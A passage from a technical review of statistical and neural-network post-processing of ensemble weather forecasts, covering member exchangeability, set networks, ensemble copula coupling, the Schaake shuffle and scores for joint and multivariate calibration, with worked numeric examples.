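Even four coefficients can be too many to estimate from a short record. Wilks and Hamill tested EMOS at 19 American weather stations, using 1 to 25 years of forecasts from a 15-member ensemble. With one year of training data, ordinary regression with a constant error variance gave better daily temperature forecasts overall than EMOS with the spread term. With 15 or 25 years, the spread term was worth including. The longer records improved the forecasts about as much as shortening the lead time by a day would have, and the amount of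 training data seemed to matter more than the choice between methods.

For wind gusts, which can't be negative, Schulz and Lerch replaced the Gaussian with a logistic distribution cut off at zero. Its location is a + b x̄ and its scale is exp(c + d log s), which is always positive. They fitted these coefficients separately for each station, month and lead time.

The COSMO-DE-EPS ensemble contained four groups of five members, each group driven by a different global model, so ignoring all the labels might have thrown away useful information. But in initial experiments, allowing for the groups seemed to make EMOS worse. It did help member-by-member correction, which shifts the ensemble mean and stretches each member's deviation from it. When each group had its own mean and coefficients, the corrected forecasts improved substantially and most traces of the groups disappeared. This required only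 six more parameters but took about 17 times as much computing time.

The difference probably arises because EMOS uses the members only to compute x̄ and s, from which it draws one smooth curve. Member-by-member correction returns 20 corrected values, so any offset between the groups that it doesn't remove remains in the output. Each corrected value still belongs to a particular run, which is an advantage over EMOS, whose forecasts for different places need a further step to restore the links between them.

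### Neural networks with summary inputs

EMOS assumes that the corrected mean is a linear function of the ensemble mean. In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) let a neural network learn this relationship instead. The network takes summaries of the ensemble and information about the station, and outputs the parameters of the predictive distribution. Training again minimises the average CRPS. Meteorologists call this kind of model a distributional regression network.

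The network can use many weather variables at once. For example, a temperature forecast might need a larger correction under clear skies than under cloud. Rasp and Lerch found that their network significantly outperformed the older methods for temperatures at German stations. Schulz and Lerch also found that adding variables other than gusts significantly improved gust forecasts. For most of these added variables, they used only the ensemble mean.

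These gains came mostly from other variables and a more flexible formula, not from a more detailed description of the gust or temperature ensemble. A fair test of whether individual members contain more information than summaries therefore has to compare two networks that use the same variables, one with summaries and one with members. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes the distributional regression network as popular and widely applied, but warns that larger networks have more weights and need more training data.

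### What the mean and variance leave out

Two ensembles can have the same mean and variance but give quite different pictures of the coming weather. Here are two six-member forecasts of a temperature near freezing:

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Members (°C) | −4, −3, −3, 3, 3, 4 | −5, −3, 0, 0, 3, 5 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Members within 1.5 °C of freezing | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

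The members of ensemble A form two clusters, as they might if cold air arrives in some runs but not in others. EMOS can't distinguish A from B. With a = c = 0 and b = d = 1, it gives both ensembles a 32% chance of a temperature within 1.5 °C of freezing. A neural network that receives only these means and variances can't distinguish the ensembles either, however many layers it has, but it may be able to if it also receives other variables, such as pressure.

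Suppose the temperature is equally likely to follow a Gaussian centred on −3 °C or one centred on +3 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A single Gaussian with the right mean and variance has an expected CRPS only 5% higher than that of the true two-peaked distribution. If the centres are at −1.5 and +1.5 °C instead, the increase is 0.8%. The average increase over a whole year would be smaller, because the forecast doesn't have two clusters every day.

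The difference is much larger for a road engineer concerned with temperatures near freezing. In the first case, the true chance of a temperature within 1.5 °C of freezing is 7%, but the single Gaussian gives 36%. A small improvement in average CRPS can therefore hide a large improvement for a particular decision on a given day.

A forecaster also has to decide whether the clusters are real, because six random draws from a single Gaussian will sometimes leave a wide gap in the middle. A correction that responds to every gap would add noise, so the full list of members is useful only with enough members and past cases to show which patterns matter.

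### Sorted members as inputs

Sorting the members by value removes the labels, keeps every value and makes several summaries easy to compute. For five sorted members, a sum with weights of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 gives the total distance over all ten pairs. For 14, 15, 17, 18 and 21 °C, this total is 34, the figure used earlier to calculate the CRPS. The first layer of a network could learn these weights, equal weights for the mean, or any weights in between.

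Bremnes (2020), in *Ensemble Postprocessing Using Quantile Function Regression Based on Neural Networks*, combined sorted inputs with a flexible output, in what later papers call a Bernstein quantile network. The network forecasts the whole quantile function Q(p), the value that the outcome should stay below with probability p. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) gives the formula as

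Q(p) = Σⱼ αⱼ Bⱼ(p), j = 0, …, d,

where Bⱼ(p) is the Bernstein polynomial C(d, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᵈ⁻ʲ and C(d, j) is a binomial coefficient. The network's outputs are the coefficients α₀ to α_d. If they increase from first to last, Q increases too, as a quantile function must.

With d = 2 and coefficients of 14, 16 and 21 °C, for instance, the median is

0.25 × 14 + 0.5 × 16 + 0.25 × 21 = 16.75 °C,

and the central 80% interval runs from 14.4 to 20.0 °C. With more coefficients, the forecast can be skewed or have two peaks. A steep stretch in the middle of Q means that few outcomes should fall there, as in the gap between two clusters. All the probability lies between the first and last coefficients, so these have to be far enough apart to include rare outcomes.

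Training uses the quantile loss at preset probability levels p. If the forecast quantile is q, the loss is p(y − q) when the outcome y is higher and (1 − p)(q − y) when it is lower. For the 90% quantile, an outcome 1 °C above the forecast gives nine times the loss of one 1 °C below, so training raises the forecast until only about 10% of outcomes exceed it.

Sorted inputs also have disadvantages, because the list has a fixed length and its positions change meaning when the ensemble grows. In a Gaussian forecast, the highest of 11 members lies on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 51 lies 2.26 above it. A network trained with 11 sorted members can't take 51 directly, and using only the top 11 would discard the lower part of the forecast distribution. A forecaster would have to interpolate 11 suitable quantiles or choose 11 members at random.

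When the correction uses several variables, sorting gusts and pressures separately loses the information about which gust came with which pressure. Sorting whole members by gust keeps the pairs together, but if two members have gusts of 20.0 and 20.1 m/s, a change of 0.2 m/s in one of them can reverse their order. Their pressures then swap columns too, and the corrected forecast can jump even though the ensemble has hardly changed.

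### Encode, pool and decode

A set network takes the members in any order and is permutation invariant by construction, meaning that reordering the members can't change its output. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey, traces the basic design to a method called Deep Sets. For members x₁, …, x_M, the output is

f(x₁, …, x_M) = ρ( (1/M) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) ).

The calculation has three steps:

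1. **Encode.** One small network φ turns each member into a list of numbers. Every member goes through the same φ, so no member has weights of its own.
2. **Pool.** The method averages these lists over the members. The average doesn't depend on their order.
3. **Decode.** A second network ρ turns the average into the parameters of the predictive distribution.

EMOS is almost a special case of a set network. If φ(x) = (x, x²), pooling gives the mean and the mean square, from which the decoder can calculate the variance. A set network, however, learns φ from data. It could add a third number that is 1 if the member lies within 1.5 °C of freezing and 0 otherwise. The pooled values would then be 0, 11.33 and 0 for ensemble A and 0, 11.33 and 0.33 for ensemble B, so the decoder could treat them differently. The survey reports that Deep Sets can approximate any permutation-invariant function if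 φ and ρ are flexible enough, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the right function from a few years of weather data.

The encoder can take all of a member's variables together, so it can capture the link between low pressure and strong gusts in the same run. The number of weights doesn't depend on M, so the same network can process 11 or 51 members. If the members are exchangeable, the average of φ passed to the decoder has the same expected value at both sizes, but the maximum would shift upwards with more members, as the highest sorted member does.

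A set transformer also lets members influence one another before pooling, using a calculation called attention. For each member i, the network computes weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1 over all members j, then adds a weighted average of their encoded values:

new valueᵢ = old valueᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The weights depend on the members' contents, not their positions. Swapping members 2 and 5 therefore swaps their new values too. The survey calls this permutation equivariance. Pooling the new values makes the output invariant to member order. A network can also skip the pooling and return the new values as corrected members. The labels then have no effect on the pooled distribution of the corrected ensemble.

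### Set networks against summaries for wind and temperature

Höhlein and colleagues tested whether set networks improve on summary statistics. They compared an encode–pool–decode network and a set transformer with the raw ensemble, EMOS and networks that took summary statistics as input. They evaluated each method by its CRPS and by the length and coverage of its prediction intervals.

In the first case study, Höhlein and colleagues corrected 20-member COSMO-DE-EPS gust forecasts at 175 German stations. In the second, which used ECMWF temperature forecasts, they trained the networks on 11-member forecasts and tested them on ensembles of 11 and 51 members. The range of a calibrated ensemble should contain 83.3% of outcomes with 11 members and 96.2% with 51, so a wider interval from the larger ensemble does not mean the forecast is worse.

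The set networks mostly matched the summary-based networks, with small advantages for temperature at short lead times. This is roughly what one would expect from the two-cluster calculation, where even a strong departure from a single Gaussian changes the average CRPS by only a few per cent. Networks with summary inputs can also recover part of the missing information from other variables.

The change from 11 to 51 members should also have done little harm. The factor 1 + 1/M between squared error and variance falls from 1.09 to 1.02. A correction fitted to 11 members would therefore make the standard deviation about 3% too large when applied to 51. For a Gaussian forecast, that raises the expected CRPS by only 0.03%.

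Höhlein and colleagues then investigated which properties of the ensembles their networks used. The basic method is to shuffle an input among forecast cases, so that the trained network receives it from the wrong case, and measure how much worse the CRPS becomes. If the CRPS hardly changes, the network made little use of that input. For ensembles, they adapted the shuffling to destroy some properties and preserve others. For example, one can exchange ensembles only between cases with nearly the same ensemble mean. Each case then has nearly the right mean but an unrelated spread and shape, so any loss of skill comes from those two properties.

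They concluded that a few properties of the ensemble contain most of the relevant information, which helps explain why the extra detail in the member values gave such a small advantage. The conclusion applies to these networks and two variables, though, and a property that matters on ten days a year could easily have little effect on an average over all days.

The paper also warns that the gust ensemble was not strictly exchangeable. A set network has no information about which model produced each member unless its designer adds it to that member's inputs. The gust results therefore show that set networks did about as well as summaries when both ignored the groups. They don't show whether a network given the groups would have done better, as member-by-member correction did for Schulz and Lerch.

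### Later tests of communication between members

Several newer networks return corrected members instead of a distribution. In *Self-attentive Transformer for Fast and Accurate Postprocessing of Temperature and Wind Speed* (2024), Van Poecke, Finn and colleagues used attention across 11 ECMWF members to correct forecasts over western and central Europe. They trained the network on 1997–2015 and tested it on 2017, at 20 lead times up to five days. The network improved on the raw ensemble's CRPS by 16.5% for temperature, 10% for wind at 10 m and 9% for wind at 100 m.

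The transformer also outperformed conventional member-by-member correction and was up to six times faster. But attention between members isn't the only difference between the two methods. The conventional method fits a separate linear formula for each grid point and lead time, whereas the transformer learns nonlinear relationships and shares its weights across the region and all lead times. The improvement over the raw ensemble doesn't show how much attention contributed either, because removing a bias alone would also lower the CRPS.

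Roberts came closer to isolating this effect by comparing the two networks for weekly temperature described earlier, only one of which passed information between members. Both used the same 18 forecast variables and improved the raw forecasts in broadly the same places, mainly by removing systematic biases over land. With nine members, the network that passed information between them seemed to perform better, but this gain came from the fair CRPS rewarding dependence between corrected members. With 100 members, that network performed slightly worse than the other. The size of this loss is uncertain because only 24 forecasts had 100 members, compared with 288 that had nine.

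A network that accepts any number of members doesn't necessarily work equally well for every ensemble size. The plain CRPS doesn't solve this problem for corrected members either. In Roberts's calculation for a linear correction of a perfectly calibrated ensemble, minimising it kept the spread equal to the typical error of the ensemble mean, but reduced the members' total variance across all cases to 69% of the correct value for three members, 90% for ten and 98% for 50.

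The networks that Höhlein and colleagues tested avoid this difficulty because they return a complete distribution. The members are only inputs, so calculating the distribution's CRPS requires no assumption about how they depend on one another. Roberts's result therefore doesn't cast doubt on the networks' small gain for temperature.

A Japanese experiment also suggests that much of the benefit of correction comes from removing errors that all members share. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) trained one neural network on the control, another on a single perturbed member and a third on the ensemble mean, then applied each network to every member separately. Correction reduced the control's typical error by about 1.2 °C, or 46%. The corrected ensembles had nearly the same skill whichever data the network was trained on. The paper suggests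 that the networks removed errors caused by coarse resolution, terrain and imperfect physics, and left some of the differences between the perturbed members.

Permutation-invariant networks are also useful when a few summary statistics from one station are not enough. Chen, Höhlein and Lerch (2025), in *Learning Low‐Dimensional Representations of Ensemble Forecast Fields Using Autoencoder‐Based Methods*, compressed whole maps of temperature and wind over Europe. With 50 members and 6,561 grid points, each forecast of one variable contains 328,050 numbers. Their permutation-invariant network compresses these numbers into a Gaussian distribution with 2 to 32 dimensions, and a decoder turns random draws from it into new maps. A simpler method, which also ignores member order, compresses each map separately and fits a Gaussian to the 50 results.

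Both methods preserved the main spatial and statistical features of the ensembles. The seventh new map has no connection with member 7 of the original ensemble, but its temperatures must still be consistent between neighboring grid points.

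## Why member labels still matter across places, variables and times

Even when a member's label says nothing about which run will be most accurate, it still records which values came from the same run. A run that brings a cold front through Hamburg at noon may also bring falling temperatures and gusts to Berlin that evening. The whole collection of values from one run, for every place, variable and lead time, is a trajectory, and exchangeability applies to trajectories as wholes. Bröcker and Kantz extend the definition accordingly. If X_k is the trajectory of member k and A₁, …, A_M are any sets of possible trajectories, then

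P(X₁ ∈ A₁, …, X_M ∈ A_M) = P(X_π(1) ∈ A₁, …, X_π(M) ∈ A_M)

for every permutation π. The same permutation applies to all places, variables and times at once.

### Three members with temperature and wind

Suppose three members forecast conditions on a snow-covered mountain road, where snow drifts if the temperature is below freezing and the wind exceeds 12 m/s. The last column shows what happens if someone sorts the temperatures and the winds separately, each from lowest to highest:

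| | Original forecast | Sorted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | −4 °C, 15 m/s | −4 °C, 4 m/s |
| Member 2 | 1 °C, 9 m/s | 1 °C, 9 m/s |
| Member 3 | 3 °C, 4 m/s | 3 °C, 15 m/s |
| Chance of frost | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of wind above 12 m/s | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of drifting snow | 1/3 | 0 |

Renaming whole members leaves all three probabilities unchanged. Sorting temperature and wind separately keeps each variable's distribution, and therefore its CRPS and rank histogram, but the probability of drifting snow falls to zero. Shuffling the two columns at random instead gives the cold member the strong wind in a third of cases, so the average probability of drifting snow is 1/9, as if temperature and wind were independent.

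If the members' temperatures and winds are shuffled separately at random, the members are still exchangeable with one another. If the outcome was exchangeable with the original members, the observed temperature is also still exchangeable with the members' temperatures, and the observed wind with their winds. But the observed pair of temperature and wind is no longer exchangeable with the members' pairs, and checking either variable alone cannot reveal this.

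Shuffling members separately at each place does more damage when a forecast combines many places. Suppose the members' temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C at each of ten stations, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two stations. The ten-station average then has a standard deviation of 0.91 °C. Shuffling the members separately at each station reduces this to about 0.32 °C, so an electricity company using the shuffled members to forecast regional heating demand would be far too confident.

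### Ensemble copula coupling

Many of the correction methods described earlier, including EMOS, produce a separate distribution for each place and variable. Values drawn from these distributions don't belong to any run. Ensemble copula coupling (ECC), which Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013) set out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, uses the raw members to put them back together:

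1. **Correct.** Fit a predictive distribution to each variable at each place and lead time separately.
2. **Draw.** Take M values from each distribution and sort them.
3. **Reorder.** For each quantity, give the lowest corrected value to the member with the lowest raw value, the second-lowest to the member with the second-lowest, and so on. Break ties at random, for example when several members predict no rain.

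Suppose correction gives temperatures of −1, 1 and 3 °C and winds of 6, 9 and 13 m/s for the mountain road. Raw member 1 was the coldest and windiest, so it receives −1 °C and 13 m/s. Member 2 receives 1 °C and 9 m/s, and member 3 receives 3 °C and 6 m/s. The chance of drifting snow is again 1/3.

A copula is the joint distribution of several variables after each value is replaced by its position within its own variable's distribution. ECC combines the corrected single-variable distributions with the copula of the raw ensemble, so it keeps the raw ensemble's rank correlations. Relabelling whole raw members only relabels the corrected ones. Reordering the members in the wind file alone, however, would make ECC pair the temperatures with the wrong winds.

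The method requires little beyond sorting, so it works for very large forecasts. Schefzik and colleagues give an example with five variables on a 500 × 500 grid at ten heights and 72 lead times, which makes 900 million quantities. In their temperature maps of Germany and its surroundings, which have 1,221 grid boxes, independent draws from the corrected distributions looked noisy, whereas ECC removed the raw forecast's cold bias and kept its spatial patterns.

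ECC assumes that the raw members are exchangeable and that the model represents the links between variables realistically. Permanent differences between members can create false links. For example, if two groups of members have means that differ by 2 °C at both of two stations, and all other variation is independent with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the raw temperatures at the two stations have a correlation of 0.5, entirely because of the offset. Even if the correction gives each station the right distribution, ECC copies this false correlation into the corrected ensemble. Removing each group's bias before ranking the members would avoid this.

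### Evenly spaced quantiles or random draws

The M values are usually the quantiles at probabilities 1/(M + 1), 2/(M + 1), …, M/(M + 1). For three members, these are the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. They split the distribution into M + 1 intervals of equal probability, so a calibrated distribution still gives a flat rank histogram. They are slightly closer together than the values that give the best plain CRPS.

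Random draws multiply the expected CRPS of a calibrated forecast by the factor 1 + 1/M given earlier, an increase of about 6% with 17 values and 2% with 51. Evenly spaced quantiles avoid most of this. In *COBASE*, Flos, François and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods for temperature after EMOS correction. Random draws had a 3–4% higher CRPS at eight Austrian stations, with 17 values, and a 0.5–2% higher CRPS at six Dutch stations, with 51.

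Poor draws also worsen joint forecasts. Flos and colleagues kept the ordering method the same and changed only how they drew the values. Drawing them at random worsened the energy score, a version of the CRPS for several quantities, by 3.5% for three stations in an Austrian valley.

A forecaster should evaluate evenly spaced values with the plain CRPS. These values are not independent draws, so they don't have the random sampling error that the fair CRPS corrects for.

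### The Schaake shuffle

The rank order can also come from past weather. *The Schaake shuffle* (Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2004) applied this approach to statistical forecasts for stations in and around four American river basins. At longer lead times, the forecasts were almost uncorrelated between stations, although the observed weather was correlated. The method randomly selects past dates from the same time of year, one for each new member. If the third date was the wettest of these dates at one station and the second-wettest at another, the third new member receives the highest corrected value at the first station and the second-highest at the other. This reordering restored almost all of the observed correlations between stations, between variables and from one day to the next.

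The Schaake shuffle doesn't use the order of the raw members, so the members need not be exchangeable. It can also produce more members than the raw ensemble has, which ECC can't. But it assumes that the links between places and times on past dates also apply to the present forecast. *A method for preferential selection of dates in the Schaake shuffle approach* (Scheuerer, Hamill and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this difficulty with a forecast for a Californian river basin in January 2010. The corrected forecast was almost dry for 66 hours and then unusually wet for about two days. The past dates had ordinary amounts of rain in both periods, so their rank order may not have suited either.

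Scheuerer and colleagues therefore choose past dates whose observed values resemble the corrected forecast distributions. Another version, Sim Schaake, uses dates on which the ensemble forecast resembled the present one, but it requires an archive of past forecasts as well as observations.

### Scores for joint forecasts

The energy score uses the CRPS formula but replaces the absolute difference between two values by the straight-line distance between two lists of values. The variogram score looks at differences between places. In its simplest form, for outcomes y and members x, it is

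VS = Σ_{i<j} ( |yᵢ − yⱼ| − (1/M) Σₖ |x_k,i − x_k,j| )².

Lower is better for both the energy score and the variogram score. Suppose three members predict (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2) °C at two stations, and the outcome is (1, 1). The energy score is 1.10, and the variogram score is 0 because the two stations have equal temperatures in every member and in the outcome. Reordering the second station's values to give (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, −2) raises the energy score only to 1.27 but raises the variogram score to 7.1.

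Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found the same contrast in a learned model that predicts weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. They drew 500 members independently for each forecast. Shuffling these members separately at each gauge hardly changed the energy score but clearly worsened the variogram score.

Even before the shuffle, the model had a worse variogram score than random draws from past years at all four lead times from 2 to 12 weeks, although its CRPS was better at all four. Independent draws from a learned model are exchangeable, but the model can still have learned the wrong correlations between places. The variogram score also responds to errors in spread at single stations, so a bad score alone doesn't prove that the correlations are wrong.

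### ECC against the Schaake shuffle

*Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) compares many ways of ordering corrected values. The tests used ECMWF's 50-member forecasts of temperature and wind two days ahead, from April to December 2016. The table gives results for 24 German stations as percentage improvements over the Schaake shuffle with dates chosen by the method of Scheuerer and colleagues. Negative numbers mean a worse score.

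| Order of the corrected values | Between stations: energy | Between stations: variogram | Temperature and wind: energy | Temperature and wind: variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links ignored | −7.8 | −9.5 | −3.8 | −0.7 |
| Schaake shuffle, random dates | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ECC, even quantiles | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| ECC, random draws | −0.1 | −3.1 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Optimised order, updated daily | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

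Restoring the links between stations mattered much more than the choice between ECC and the Schaake shuffle. Ignoring these links hurt wind forecasts at 129 stations even more, making the variogram score 27% worse. Lakatos chose the settings of the Schaake methods using the test period itself. This probably makes them look slightly better relative to ECC, which has no settings to choose.

The optimised order is Lakatos's own method. It starts from the rank order of 50 past observations and tries 50,000 swaps of two ranks at a single station, keeping a swap only if it lowers a combination of the energy and variogram scores on past forecasts. The method therefore has an advantage in comparisons that use those two scores. No method was best on all the rank histograms that Lakatos examined.

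The simplest version uses the same optimised order every day. If member 7 gets the third-lowest temperature in Berlin on one day, it gets the third-lowest every day. The labels then carry information, and the first ten members would be a biased sample of the ensemble. Shuffling whole members each day would make them exchangeable again without changing any joint probability.

The better source of rank order also depends on the place. For temperature and dew point at six Dutch stations, Flos and colleagues found that ECC's energy score was 2.3% better than that of the Schaake shuffle with random dates, but in the Austrian valley it was 2.2% worse. This may be because the model's grid, with a spacing of about 11 km, was too coarse to represent how temperatures vary together between a valley and the summit above it. The Austrian ensemble also wasn't exchangeable, because its members used different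 physics, but this is a less likely explanation because ECC slightly outperformed the Schaake shuffle for two other groups of Austrian stations using the same ensemble.

### Rank histograms for whole fields

To build a rank histogram, a forecaster has to reduce each member's field and the observed field to a single number. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) recommends simple rules with a clear meaning, such as the average over all stations or the variance between them. If the observed field is exchangeable with the members' fields, the numbers are exchangeable too, and each rank is equally likely by the counting argument given earlier.

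The average across stations can reveal errors that don't appear in single-station histograms. In the ten-station example, shuffling the members separately at each station leaves every station's histogram flat if the original ensemble was calibrated. But with 50 members, the observed ten-station average would lie outside the ensemble's range on more than 40% of days instead of 4%.

A rule can also use the other fields, as long as it treats the members and the outcome alike. Measuring how far each field lies from the ensemble mean breaks this condition, because each member contributes to the mean but the outcome doesn't. If ten members and the outcome are drawn independently from the same distribution, the outcome's average squared distance from the members' mean is 22% larger than a member's, so a perfect ensemble would look too narrow. Using the mean of all 11 fields removes the problem.

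The minimum-spanning-tree histogram described earlier meets the condition because it leaves out each field in turn. Suppose three members predict (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) °C at two stations, and the outcome is (4, 4). The shortest network connecting the remaining points has length 2 when the outcome is left out, and 6 or 6.4 when a member is left out. The outcome therefore gets the lowest rank, which correctly identifies it as the outlier.

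Bröcker and Kantz derive the exchangeability of the tree lengths from this symmetry. A tree's length doesn't depend on the order of its fields, so permuting exchangeable fields permutes the lengths in the same way and leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

Too many low ranks mean that the outcome often lies far from the members, but the histogram doesn't show whether the cause is bias, too little spread or wrong correlations. Units also matter because a variable with large numerical values can dominate the lengths. Allen and colleagues advise putting variables on a common scale, using either past data or a calculation that treats members and outcome symmetrically.

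### The fair Box ordinate transform

For Gaussian forecasts, one can check joint calibration without ranking the outcome among the members. The Box ordinate transform starts from the squared distance between the outcome y and the ensemble mean m, scaled by the ensemble's covariance matrix S:

D² = (y − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − m).

The scaling accounts for correlations. If two stations nearly always have similar temperatures, an outcome that is warm at one and cold at the other gets a large D² even when neither temperature is unusual.

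If we knew the true mean and covariance of a calibrated forecast for p quantities, D² would follow a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. The transform, which is the probability of a larger D² under that distribution, would then be uniform between 0 and 1, and its histogram would be flat. But an ensemble gives only estimates of the mean and covariance. With three quantities and ten members, D² averages 5.9 instead of 3, which explains the skewed histogram in the simulation described earlier.

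Baran and Leutbecher derived the exact distribution for M independent Gaussian members. Their fair version is

u = 1 − F_{p,M−p}[ M(M − p) D² / (p(M² − 1)) ],

where F_{p,M−p} is the distribution function of the F distribution with p and M − p degrees of freedom. It is uniform for a calibrated ensemble of any size larger than p. With a single quantity, the factor in front of D² becomes M/(M + 1), which is the familiar correction for the uncertainty of the ensemble mean.

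They tested it on ECMWF's 100-member forecasts for the northern mid-latitudes from September to November 2023. In the first test, one member served as the outcome and 8 to 64 of the others formed the ensemble. This outcome is exchangeable with the members by design, so any unevenness beyond chance must come from the method. The fair histogram was almost perfectly flat at every ensemble size for the two components of the wind at 200 hPa, and nearly flat for two-day temperature forecasts at four and nine points.

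The hardest case was the wind at six heights, which makes 12 quantities. With 16 members, the uncorrected version put nearly all two-day forecasts into the lowest two bars of the histogram, while the fair version gave only a very slight U shape. At ten days, the fair histogram had a clear U shape that grew stronger with more members. The forecasts were no longer close to Gaussian, so the formula didn't apply even though the outcome was exchangeable with the members. Ranking tree lengths would have avoided this problem because it requires only exchangeability.

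Baran and Leutbecher then compared the two-day forecasts with ECMWF's analyses. The histogram for the wind at 200 hPa stayed almost flat, but the other three had too many low values, meaning the outcome was too often far from the ensemble mean. Relative to the ensemble spread, the biases of those three forecasts were about twice as large as for the wind at 200 hPa. The covariances had no substantial error, so bias was the likely cause.

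Errors can also cancel in this check. In one simulation, the members' variances and correlations were both too large, yet the fair histogram was almost flat. Baran and Leutbecher recommend also checking each variable separately, which would expose the wrong variances, and repeating the transform for smaller groups of variables. The smaller groups help when some correlations are too high and others too low, because these errors can cancel in the full histogram and checks of single variables cannot detect them.
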